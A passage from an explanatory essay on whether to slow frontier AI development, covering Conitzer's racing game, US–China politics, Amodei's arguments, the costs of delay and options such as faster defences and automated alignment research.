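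Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. A second lab adds some danger because it gives thieves another target. But if both labs rely on the same flawed alignment method, much of the danger is shared. When r is 3/2, starting a second project after a rival has already started is worthwhile only if the second project adds less than two thirds as much danger as the first.

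The game simplifies a lot. It assumes that both players face the same damage and make a single clear decision, whereas labs are automating research gradually. Conitzer suggests that defining a red line could create such a decision.

Agreeing on where that line should be is also hard. Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the participants disagreed because they had very different outcomes in mind, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

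### The case against slowing down

The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei. The worry about falling behind is serious, because AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, and a country that slowed down alone might never regain its lead.

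But Trump's argument also makes an agreement more valuable. Suppose that in Conitzer's game, one player's gain is entirely the other's loss. If both start, their gains and losses cancel out, so even slight damage leaves them worse off than if neither had started. Racing is attractive only to a player who expects to win clearly, as Trump presumably does.

The size of the lead therefore matters. If the leader gains 30 index points a year and its rival gains 15, the leader can halve its pace without losing any of its lead. This stops working once the rival automates its own research or steals the leader's methods. Alberto considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, but Chan and colleagues cite a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. If open developers kept up their pace, they could catch up during a four-month pause.

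China's reaction shows how difficult an agreement would be. Amodei wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and prevent it from overtaking the US during a slowdown. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". Beijing has reason to refuse a plan that would keep it behind, so an agreement would probably have to offer it something in return.

Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay. On the other hand, if the benefits would last a century, delaying them by a year loses about 1% of them, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing them permanently by more than about one percentage point. But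 this calculation assumes that benefits to future people can make up for the death of someone who is ill now, and that person has good reason to reject the assumption.

Companies also have commercial reasons to support a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and a limit on progress could protect companies that were already ahead. A limit on only the most capable models would be less useful to the leaders because it would let competitors catch up.

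The acceleration may also fade without any intervention. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that even Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. This uncertainty is a good argument against imposing a strict speed limit now, but a much weaker one against preparing a limit that takes effect only if measurements show a dangerous acceleration.

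### Faster defences

People who oppose slowing down can still support faster defences. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power to encourage safety research. Governments could also fund medical defences against biological attacks and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. These measures would help defences keep pace, mainly at the cost of public money.

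Automating alignment research is a riskier way to catch up. Conitzer argues that if AI takes over this work completely, building that AI is the last alignment work people will do, and they would have to get it right without knowing what kinds of systems it would later have to align. He considers it better than nothing if labs go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". Other defences, such as stocks of masks and cleaner indoor air, don't require anyone to trust an AI system, and governments can start on them now.
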